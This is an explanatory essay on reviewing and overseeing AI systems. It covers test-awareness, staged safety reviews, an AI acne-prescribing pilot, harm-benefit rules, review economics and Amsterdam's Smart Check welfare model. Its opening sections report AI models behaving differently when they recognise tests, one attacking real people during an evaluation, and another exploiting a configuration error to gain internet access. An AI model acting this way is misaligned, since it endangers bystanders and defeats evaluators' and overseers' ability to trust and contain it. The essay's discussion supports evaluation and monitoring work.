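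Reviewers should give a good test result less weight if the model may have recognised the test. Suppose they initially think a model is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and a trustworthy model passes their test 95 per cent of the time. If an untrustworthy model doesn't recognise the test and passes 40 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is trustworthy from 50 to 70 per cent. If an untrustworthy model recognises the test and passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 51 per cent.

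During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

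The main remedy is to compare test results with records of real use, which OpenAI has started to do. This requires developers to be able to monitor real use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than expected. Developers therefore also need to limit what a model can access, so that safety does not depend entirely on the model behaving well.

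### Risk before release

The attack in UK AISI's test and the break-ins that Anthropic reported both happened during evaluations, so a review just before launch would have come too late. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats weak controls on training, internal use and containment as one gap in Britain's rules, and the lack of safety evidence before release as another.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI aspires for these documents to be full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

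OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which describes these checks:

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI checks |
|---|---|---|
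| Research | Isolated computers, with no live internet during training | Whether teams of its own models can get past the barriers; all activity by frontier research models |
| Use by staff | The internet and company systems | Beforehand, whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Public release | Outside users and their systems | Further safety tests and alerts from staff use; outside parties also test the most capable models and their protections against misuse |

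The move from research to staff use may be the most important, because the model then gains access to the internet and company systems. Yet EconoTimes mentions outside testers only at the release stage. It is also unclear whether a failed review is final. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, and the board's safety committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

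OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which would help in another attack like the one on Hugging Face if the monitors detect it.

A developer can stop serving a model from its own computers after release, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. For a model with downloadable weights, the review before release is the last one that can keep it from people who would misuse it.

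### Utah's acne prescriptions

An organisation can respond to some of this uncertainty by reducing oversight gradually as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with a Nolla Health AI system that can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The pilot began on 5 October 2026, and the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

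If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate may still be above zero, with a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3 per cent. If each patient has the same probability *p* of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, which is roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no serious errors in 500 patients lowers the bound to about 0.6 per cent.

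A higher rate is possible, but it would have produced such a clean record less than one time in 20. The upper bound of 3 per cent would mean 12 serious errors among the next 400 patients, whose prescriptions no physician checks in advance, and 0.6 per cent would mean 60 in every 10,000 patients. The true numbers could be much lower. These limits may be acceptable for acne creams but would be alarming for insulin, where a wrong dose can kill.

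The calculation also assumes that the physician recognises every serious error. If the physician notices only half, both bounds double, to about 6 and 1.2 per cent. An error may be invisible at first, for example if the AI mistakes another disease for acne and the patient gets worse only a month later. A physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may also read the next one less carefully.

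The overall upper bound holds only if future patients resemble the first 500 and one patient's error doesn't make another's more likely. Even then, it is a poor guide to the risk for small groups. If only ten of the 500 patients are pregnant and none of them suffers a serious error, the upper bound for pregnant patients is 26 per cent. This is one reason Saini and colleagues don't set a fixed number of patients for each stage of testing. They think the number should depend on how rare the outcome is, how precise the estimate has to be, and whether each important group is large enough.

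Finally, the system must stay the same during the review. Suppose the company replaces the model after patient 480, and the physician still finds no serious errors by patient 500. Only 20 of the 500 cases involve the new model, so the upper bound on its rate of serious errors is 14 per cent. A model that made serious errors with 5 per cent of patients would still have a 36 per cent chance of making none in 20 cases. After a major change, the safest course is to restart the count and have a physician approve each prescription in advance. Correcting a spelling mistake on a screen wouldn't justify that, but someone other than the company should decide which changes are minor.

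A weekly sample is a weak safeguard against a sudden change. Suppose the AI treats 400 patients a week and an update raises its serious error rate to 2 per cent, or eight patients a week. A physician who checks 20 of the 400 has a 33 per cent chance of seeing an error in a given week. Finding the first error would take three weeks on average, by which time about 24 patients would have been affected. Checking 100 patients a week would raise the weekly chance to 87 per cent. The sample could be larger for a few weeks after each update and then shrink again.

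### When to look again

Reviewers don't have time to repeat a full examination after every change, so they need to agree in advance which events call for another look and how much to check. Ngwu lists new software versions, altered data feeds, new devices, different populations and redesigned workflows as reasons for a reassessment in proportion to the change. In practice this could look like the following:

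| What changes | Example | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier ships an update | Saved test cases, especially those the old version got right |
| The data | A form or a laboratory machine changes | Whether each input still means the same thing |
| The people | A hospital tool moves to family practices | False alarms and missed cases among local patients |
| The use | Staff start asking a letter-writing chatbot for advice | Whether the new use is high-impact |
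| The system's access | A chatbot gains the ability to send email | What it could now do without a person's approval |
| The workflow | Officers stop ranking applicants before seeing the score | Whether people still notice the system's errors |

Organisations should also review AI systems after incidents and complaints, and at regular intervals, because some changes go unnoticed. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to consider updating the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

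The review body should also decide in advance what result will stop the system, since a project team can usually find an explanation for a bad figure after seeing it. The council could have set a rule that officers would return to ranking by hand the same day if applicants who need adapted homes fell ten places on average. It would also have needed to name the person who receives the figures and has the authority to order that return.

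## Weighing harm against benefit

Nearly every system that reaches a review body would help some people and hurt others. Reviewers who agree about the facts can still disagree about approval because they weigh harm against benefit by different rules. For example, a council that decides in advance to switch off a housing tool after a ten-place drop has set a limit on how much harm it will accept.

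### Four rules and one clinic

Suppose a clinic uses a scheduling program that gives the worst slots to patients it predicts will miss their appointments. The clinic has 10,000 patients a year, who all waited 30 days before the program was introduced. With the program, 9,000 of them wait 21 days and 1,000 wait 51.

One rule is to choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, which reviewers calculate by multiplying each possible benefit and harm by its probability and subtracting the total harm from the total benefit. Suppose a program shortens the wait for 9,000 patients by nine days each, or 81,000 days in total, and lengthens it for 1,000 patients by 21 days each, or 21,000 days. The patients gain 60,000 days overall, so the reviewers approve it. But they have assumed that a day matters equally to everyone. If the 1,000 patients have already waited a month, and each extra day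 does them four times as much harm as a result, the harm is equivalent to 84,000 days. That exceeds the benefit, so the reviewers should refuse.

The clinic could instead set a maximum tolerable risk, a limit that no benefit can justify exceeding. If no group of patients may wait longer than six weeks on average, 51 days is too long and the reviewers refuse approval. Such a limit is easy to check, and an enthusiastic project team can't use a forecast to get around it. But because it ignores what the system achieves, it would forbid a program that saved lives if one group waited 43 days on average, and would allow a useless program that kept waits within six weeks.

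British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court case about a miner's death, this has meant taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose the clinic could phone patients the day before and stop double-booking the same person twice in a row, for $20,000 a year. The unlucky 1,000 would then wait 33 days, and the average wait would rise only from 24 days to 25. The reviewers would insist on this, but probably not on hiring another doctor for $300,000 to remove the last three days. The rule can leave a serious risk in place if every remaining precaution costs too much, so British regulators combine it with an upper limit on risk.

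The fourth rule is that some rights outweigh any benefit to other people. If most of the 1,000 patients had missed earlier appointments because of a disability, reviewers who treat equal access to care as such a right would reject the program even if it saved a million days.

Courts seldom treat rights as exempt from weighing. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined people's data to look for welfare fraud. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, the court held that SyRI violated the right to private and family life and noted a risk of bias against poorer people and immigrants. But European law allows a government to interfere with private life if the interference is necessary and proportionate, so judges must still compare the intrusion with its purpose. Only a few rights, such as the right not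 to be tortured, are exempt. A review body that wants to exempt other rights should name them before it sees a proposal.

Official rules tend to mix these approaches. In a memorandum, OMB tells US agencies to stop using a high-impact system if "proper risk mitigation is not possible", a limit with no numerical threshold. It also asks agencies to put in effort in proportion to the risk. Langevin describes the memorandum as a move away from precaution and towards trading benefits against risks.

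Reviewers can sensibly check rights and limits first, because those checks don't depend on the benefits the project team predicts. They can then demand the practicable precautions, and finally ask whether the system is still worth having. With the phone calls and the change to double-booking, the clinic's program would meet the six-week limit and still save 50,000 days. The reviewers would have to find out who the 1,000 patients are before approving it.

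### The choice of comparison

Those 50,000 days come from comparing the program with the clinic's old system. Suppose the clinic could instead phone every patient, which would cut everyone's wait to 26 days. Compared with phone calls alone, the program's average wait of 25 days saves only one more day, and 1,000 patients wait a week longer. Few reviewers would approve it on those terms. A team that wants to buy a program has little reason to mention the phone calls, so the reviewers need to ask about simpler tools.

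Comparing an AI system with current practice is usually fair when somebody has to make the decision anyway, as with housing. It is less fair when the organisation could stop the activity altogether. For example, a city that wants software to choose which welfare recipients get a home visit should also consider making fewer visits.

Comparing error rates can mislead as well. If officers check 1,000 people each year and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of them, they accuse 50 innocent people. A program that wrongly accuses only 2 per cent may still accuse more innocent people, because it is cheap to run and the city may use it more widely. If it checks 10,000 people a year, it wrongly accuses 200.

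Whatever the comparison, a total can hide harm to a few people, as the clinic's average does. The same people may also be harmed repeatedly. Someone whose appointment is seven weeks away is more likely to forget it, and missing it would lead the program to give them another bad slot. Reviewers should therefore check both how the worst-off group fares and whether the same people are in it each month.

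### The research-ethics standard

Universities and hospitals have long had to weigh the risks of research on people. In the United States, an institutional review board, a committee that approves such research, applies the federal regulation 45 CFR 46.111. Cal State East Bay's *Criteria for Approval or Suspension of Research* reproduces its wording, and the Justice Department's version in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, matches it. Researchers must minimise the risks to participants. The board must then find that the remaining risks are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects" and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

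The regulation also requires the board to weigh only the risks and benefits of the research itself, leaving out those of treatments that participants would receive anyway. If a participant takes a standard drug that they would have taken regardless, the drug's side effects don't count against the study.

Under the regulation, boards should also not count as risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Suppose a university wants to use 500 volunteers' financial records to develop a model that predicts welfare fraud. The board can ask whether the records might leak, but it should not refuse because a city might later use the model to investigate innocent families.

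This exclusion is lopsided, because the board may count the importance of the knowledge in the study's favour but not the harm that people could do with it. There are good reasons for it in research, since a committee of professors can't foresee every use of a discovery, and some members might block studies whose political implications they dislike. These reasons are much weaker when a city is about to use the finished model, because the effect on the families is then the main thing to review. If a project team says its system "has ethics approval", it may mean only that the study's volunteers were protected.

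### What a review is worth

Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval lets through a system that does more harm than good, and a false rejection blocks or delays one that does more good than harm. The value of reviewing a proposal depends on both:

Value = *p*·*d*·*H* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*B* − *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the proposal is harmful, *d* is the share of harmful proposals reviewers catch, and *H* is the harm they avoid by catching one. On the other side, *f* is the share of good proposals they reject, *B* is the benefit lost with each rejection, and *c* is the cost of the review.

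Suppose reviewers catch 60 per cent of harmful proposals and wrongly reject 10 per cent of good ones. A harmful system would cause $5 million of damage, a good one would bring $1 million of benefit, and a review costs $50,000. If one proposal in ten is harmful, each review would avoid $300,000 of harm on average, lose $90,000 of benefit and cost $50,000, so the organisation would gain $160,000. If only one in 50 is harmful, each review would avoid $60,000 of harm on average, lose $98,000 of benefit and cost $50,000, so the organisation would lose $88,000.

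Review breaks even when *p* = (*fB* + *c*)/(*dH* + *fB*), which is about 4.8 per cent here. At the lower risk, most of the loss comes from good systems that are never deployed, and the organisation would lose $38,000 on each proposal even if the reviewers were unpaid.

The main argument for sorting proposals by risk is that reviewing only the riskier ones can bring a net gain even when reviewing all of them would bring a net loss. Suppose an organisation receives 100 proposals, of which 20 have a 10 per cent chance of being harmful and 80 have a 2 per cent chance. Compared with no review, reviewing only the 20 gains the organisation $3.2 million, while reviewing all 100 loses it $3.8 million.

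The organisation should consider the size of the harm as well as its probability. If a harmful system would do $50 million of damage instead of $5 million, review would break even with only one harmful proposal in 200. A cheaper check that costs $5,000, catches 30 per cent of harmful proposals and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good ones would gain the organisation about $5,000 on each low-risk proposal, which is a reason to give the email program its one-page form.

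Research ethics works similarly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) exempts some research and allows expedited review of certain studies that involve no more than minimal risk, and of minor changes to approved studies. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations*, the university may adapt the federal criteria for minimal-risk studies that no federal agency conducts, supports or regulates.

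Nobody knows these quantities precisely. The project team usually supplies *B*, and a team under financial pressure to launch will tend to overestimate it. *f* is the hardest to measure because a rejected tool leaves no record of the good it would have done. An organisation could learn something about *f* by running a few rejected tools without acting on their answers, then checking those answers later. The formula also leaves out what teams do before they submit a proposal, when the prospect of review may make them more careful or less careful.

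Even so, rough figures can settle some arguments. If reviewers and managers disagree about whether *p* is 10 or 20 per cent, they don't need to resolve it, because review is worthwhile either way. If the disagreement is between 2 and 10 per cent, they should resolve it before paying for a full examination.

### Conditional approval

Reviewers who doubt a proposal can approve it conditionally instead of refusing it, for example as a small pilot with an end date. This can reduce both the harm from mistakenly approving a harmful system and the benefit lost by mistakenly refusing a useful one.

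Suppose that whenever the reviewers would have refused a proposal, they order a $100,000 pilot instead. If the system is good, the delay loses only 30 per cent of its benefit. If it is harmful, the pilot reveals this in time to prevent 90 per cent of the damage. When one proposal in ten is harmful, the average gain from a review is $178,000, compared with $160,000 when the reviewers refuse outright.

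The pilot has to expose harm early, though. If 30 per cent of the damage happened before anyone noticed, the average gain would fall to $118,000 and refusal would be better. A pilot therefore suits a housing tool if officers can check its ranking each month. It is a poor fit for a system whose first serious error could kill someone, or whose harm takes years to appear.

Someone also has to enforce the conditions. A pilot with no end date can become permanent because staff get used to the tool, and by then switching it off looks riskier than keeping it. It's safer for permission to expire unless the reviewers renew it.

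### Adding another approver

Organisations often respond to a scandal by requiring another person's approval for decisions. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared the mistakes made by hierarchies, where a project needs everyone's approval, with those made by polyarchies, where any one person can approve it.

Suppose each reviewer approves 90 per cent of good systems and 30 per cent of harmful ones, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Different arrangements of the same reviewers then give very different results:

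| Who must approve | Good systems approved | Harmful systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Both of two reviewers | 81% | 9% |
| Either of two reviewers | 99% | 51% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 22% |
| Both of two, or both of a fresh pair on appeal | 96% | 17% |

Requiring both signatures cuts false approvals by more than two-thirds but almost doubles false rejections, from 10 to 19 per cent. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) describes the same trade-off in a committee of fixed size, where requiring wider agreement reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Adding reviewers can reduce both kinds of error, as the last two rows show, but the organisation has to pay for them.

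Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, give a simple way to decide whether to require both reviewers' signatures or accept either one. The choice matters only when the reviewers disagree, so an organisation should require both signatures if the systems they disagree about do more harm than good on average. Reviewers might, for example, disagree about 18 per cent of good systems and 42 per cent of harmful ones.

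Suppose again that a good system is worth $1 million and a harmful one costs $5 million. If ten of 100 proposals are harmful, the reviewers will disagree about roughly 16 good systems, worth $16 million, and four harmful ones, which would cost $21 million, so the organisation should require both signatures. If only five are harmful, the disagreements cover $17 million of benefit and about $10.5 million of harm, so one signature should be enough. Requiring both signatures becomes worthwhile when more than about 8 per cent of proposals are harmful. An organisation that requires two signatures for everything will lose money on its safer proposals, for much the same reason as one that reviews everything in full.

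An organisation can also have the "either" arrangement without intending to. If a project team can choose between two review offices, or try the second after the first refuses, a harmful system gets two chances of approval. Similarly, if a vendor offers a harmful tool to ten councils that each have one reviewer like this, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will approve it. The councils could prevent much of this by telling one another what they refused and why.

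Unlike the reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model, real reviewers often rely on the same vendor report, so a second approval adds less assurance. Real reviewers can also explain their reasons, whereas those in the model tell one another only yes or no. An explanation may let the project team fix the fault, which is better than approving or rejecting the system as it stands.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

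Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam tried to follow nearly all the usual advice when it built a model to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers in the city decide which applications look suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing the model, called Smart Check, to choose the applications instead. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

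The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and past benefits. Its designers chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and left out gender, nationality and age. They consulted the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

The Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed the experiment. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the experiment disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

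The four rules would have supported different decisions at that point. The city eventually spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Even a one-in-four chance of saving €2.4 million would have covered that within a year of use, so expected net benefit favoured going ahead, at least if the city ignored the distress of people it investigated wrongly. The project team also had a limit, because it knew the city would cancel the project if any bias could not be corrected. Dropping characteristics was a feasible precaution. The Participation Council's argument was about rights, so no improvement in accuracy could answer it.

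### What the bias tests found

The city then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

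Whether a model is biased, and against whom, can depend on what the tester counts. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
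| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and to Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. The choice is defensible, but it is a judgment about values, and a statistician has no special authority to make it.

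The team then changed how much weight past cases had in training, according to nationality. This almost removed the gap the team was targeting, but the gap on the last measure grew and the model became more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, reducing one gap can widen another. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned in a letter that correcting for migration background as a whole could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off in ways that would be hard to detect.

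### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, lists the safeguards. One employee checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, a second carried out any investigation, and a third made the final decision.

The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had but was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. It was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, roughly the reverse of what the first tests had found.

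Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for an alert too low. More than half of the cases in the training data needed investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the new bias was harder to explain, though part of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. A gap at least that large would appear about 15 per cent of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag a man or a woman.

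A better comparison between the model and the caseworkers would have helped. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, reviewers should have made that comparison a condition of the pilot.

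Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that a pilot that showed enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify.

### Was stopping Smart Check a success of oversight?

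In some ways it was, because the city tested the model on a limited group, published enough for journalists to check its work, and had someone with the authority to stop. Without such safeguards, the Dutch national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years in a childcare benefits scandal that involved an algorithm.

The expert reviewers deserve less of the credit. If three reviewers like those in the earlier example had each independently assessed whether Smart Check would do more harm than good, all three would have approved a harmful system less than 3 per cent of the time. The three bodies that approved Smart Check were probably answering narrower questions. A data protection officer, for example, can correctly find that a model handles personal data lawfully without knowing whether it will work.

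The Participation Council reached the city's eventual conclusion 20 months before the city did, at almost no cost. This is good evidence for listening to affected people, but it doesn't show that they could predict which models would fail. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, and a body that opposes every version of a tool will be right about all the bad ones. To judge the council fairly, the city would also need to know how often it would have rejected a good model.

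Stopping could have been a false rejection, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision", and Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. A city that won't use a model until it can rule out bias is requiring zero bias, a standard its caseworkers don't meet either. Rotterdam also stopped developing an improved model for selecting welfare recipients for re-examination because, according to the Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, it couldn't rule out bias.

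But Smart Check also failed a much easier test, because it left applicants worse off than the biased caseworkers had. It led to more investigations without being noticeably better at choosing them, so stopping that version was right. Another year of work might have produced a better one, at further cost. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, raised the possibility of hiring people to contact residents personally instead. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

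The city has made it harder for others to learn from the experiment. The register marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim that the model selects applications better than staff do. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" but leaves out its request to end the project. The city abolished the council in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and does not connect it to Smart Check.

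Amsterdam still has to deal with bias among its caseworkers. It promised a report on this but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council, Groot Wassink wrote that nobody can prevent human bias completely and described plans to add random checks to the ones staff make when something looks suspicious. Random checks would show how often each group's applications contain errors, regardless of whom the staff suspect. Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations, which covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate.

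## Whether expert review reduces harm

Amsterdam knows what Smart Check cost and how its pilot performed, but not how many people the model would have wrongly flagged if the city had deployed it without oversight. Without an estimate of that number, nobody can say how much good the oversight did.

The effect of expert review is the harm that would have happened without it, minus the harm that happened with it. If a hospital's AI tools would have seriously injured ten patients this year without review, but injured seven with it, review prevented three serious injuries. Delaying or blocking good systems counts against review separately, as in the formula for the value of a review.

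Organisations report reviewers' activity (how many systems they examined), their influence (how many systems changed as a result) or the satisfaction of the people involved more often than they report reductions in harm. For example, a hospital might report that its reviewers examined 60 tools and changed 25, and that nine in ten project teams were satisfied. The tools could still have injured ten patients, because the reviewers might have spent their time on the wording of user manuals, and teams tend to like reviewers who ask for little. Another hospital's reviewers might prevent three injuries even though they examined only five tools and every team was dissatisfied.

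The easier measures, such as the share of serious faults found, still have some use. Review usually prevents harm only if reviewers find a fault, the organisation acts on it and the remedy works. If reviewers find 60 per cent of serious faults, managers act on half of those findings and 80 per cent of the remedies work, review prevents 24 per cent of the harm. A figure near zero at any step means that review can have prevented little harm, except by making teams more careful beforehand. A high figure is less informative because another step may fail.

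### Why prevented harm is hard to count

Any injuries that expert review prevents can't be counted, because they never appear in medical records or lawsuits. Reviewers who get a sepsis model corrected can't identify the patients who survived because of the correction. They also can't count the bad ideas that teams dropped because they didn't want to defend them in front of a panel.

Serious harm is also rare enough that chance can hide a large effect of review. Suppose 5 per cent of unreviewed systems cause serious harm and review halves that rate. A study would need about 900 reviewed and 900 unreviewed systems to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. That total is about four times the number of systems that US federal agencies labelled high-impact in 2025.

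Recorded harm can rise while actual harm falls. Suppose a tool causes 20 incidents a year at a hospital, and staff report four of them. The review body then requires a better design and an easier way to report problems. Incidents fall to 12, but staff report nine of them, so recorded incidents more than double.

User feedback can decline after an AI system moves from a pilot to routine use. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a university hospital in Brussels that added an AI assistant to its record-keeping software. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened the assistant to all staff, and 1,028 people used it over five months. Users sent less feedback than they had during the pilot. Griot and colleagues think people stop volunteering reports once a tool becomes routine. Reviewers who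 relied on feedback alone could not have known whether the assistant was causing fewer problems or users had just stopped reporting them. Griot and colleagues recommend adding automatic monitoring.

Comparing reviewed systems with unreviewed ones is misleading because organisations review the riskiest systems. Suppose an organisation reviews its 100 riskiest systems, 20 of which would otherwise have caused harm, and the reviewers prevent half of those cases. Ten of the reviewed systems (10 per cent) still cause harm. Of the 400 safer systems that the organisation does not review, eight (2 per cent) cause harm. The rate of harm is five times as high among the reviewed systems, even though review prevented ten cases.

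### What organisations measure instead

In *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort asked people who work with AI how their organisations govern it. They interviewed 17 of the 35 people they contacted, between July and September 2023. Eight of the 17 worked at organisations with a review board for algorithms. Four of those boards were in health, two in finance, one in government and one at a technology company. Five of the eight boards could decide whether an algorithm went ahead.

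Almost none of the interviewees could say how they would know if a board was succeeding. Four of them tracked figures such as the number of reviews, approvals or registered tools, but nobody gave a clear threshold for success. For two boards, the measure was still "to be determined".

One health board counted the problems it caught before deployment, which comes closer to measuring prevented harm. But that number also rises when project teams get careless. Reviewers who catch 25 of a careless team's 50 faults will look more useful than reviewers who catch 8 of a careful team's 10. Yet the careless team launches with 25 faults and the careful team with 2.

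One of the finance boards treated the absence of public failures as success. But a bank that would have one public failure every ten years without review has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one in any given year, even if its reviewers prevent nothing.

The lack of a good measure can put reviewers' jobs at risk. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees described a tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said that people saw this kind of governance as losing money because it slows development. One said that staff who do this work are often among the first to be fired, since they score badly on measures designed for people who write code. The delays, by contrast, are easy to see. At one health organisation, full approval could take more than a year for a tool that runs inside electronic health records, while a finance interviewee said that low-risk approvals could be almost instant.

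Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are "among the more impactful" ways to govern AI inside an organisation. They base this on interviewees' opinions and did not compare harm at organisations with and without a board. They recruited some interviewees at a conference on fairness and accountability, and deliberately chose technical staff who were likely to take part in this work. These interviewees are well placed to describe how a board operates, but they may think better of it than a typical engineer does, and they may not know what happens to its advice higher up.

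Microsoft publishes similar counts. The company requires its teams to report uses of AI that could seriously affect people, and it said in May 2024 that its Sensitive Uses team had received more than 900 submissions since July 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. These self-reported figures suggest that employees know about the process and use it, but they don't show whether the team's reviews changed anything.

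### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has studied the influence of its reviewers more closely. In 2020 it began requiring researchers who applied for certain AI grants to submit about a page on how their project could harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of experts from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology reviews the statements, and researchers don't get the money until they complete the process.

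Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report on the first 41 proposals. The panel asked for a further response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, or 39 per cent of all proposals. Three of the small projects went through more than one round, and the panel eventually supported every proposal.

Some researchers made specific promises. One team planned AI tutors that would learn how to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel saw that such a system could raise its score by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those at risk of dropping out. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the system with diverse groups of students and work with experts in educational equity. Another team was developing a way to detect stress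 at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. It agreed to explain the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper about the project.

Of the 35 researchers with small grants, 23 then replied to a survey. In 58 per cent of the answers, researchers said that the review had influenced their project's design. If everyone who didn't reply would have said no, the share among all 35 would be about 38 per cent. All who replied were willing to go through the process again, though more than a third of those whose proposals hadn't been sent back would do so only if they had to.

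Interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects suggested a more modest effect. Four named a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team studying buildings and well-being said it might reorganise its research around privacy. Six more expected the review to affect their projects but had barely started them. Five reported no change, which may be reasonable because the panel had approved most projects without requesting changes.

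Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few had applied for the grants partly because of the review. They also note that the interviews ended in February 2021, too early to find out whether teams had kept their promises or whether anybody had avoided harm as a result.

By November 2024 the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported in a letter to the National Science Foundation that bias came up in 80 per cent of projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent, worsening inequality in 60 per cent and loss of privacy in 45 per cent. These percentages don't show whether bias is a real and common problem in the projects or a concern that researchers have learned to write on the form.

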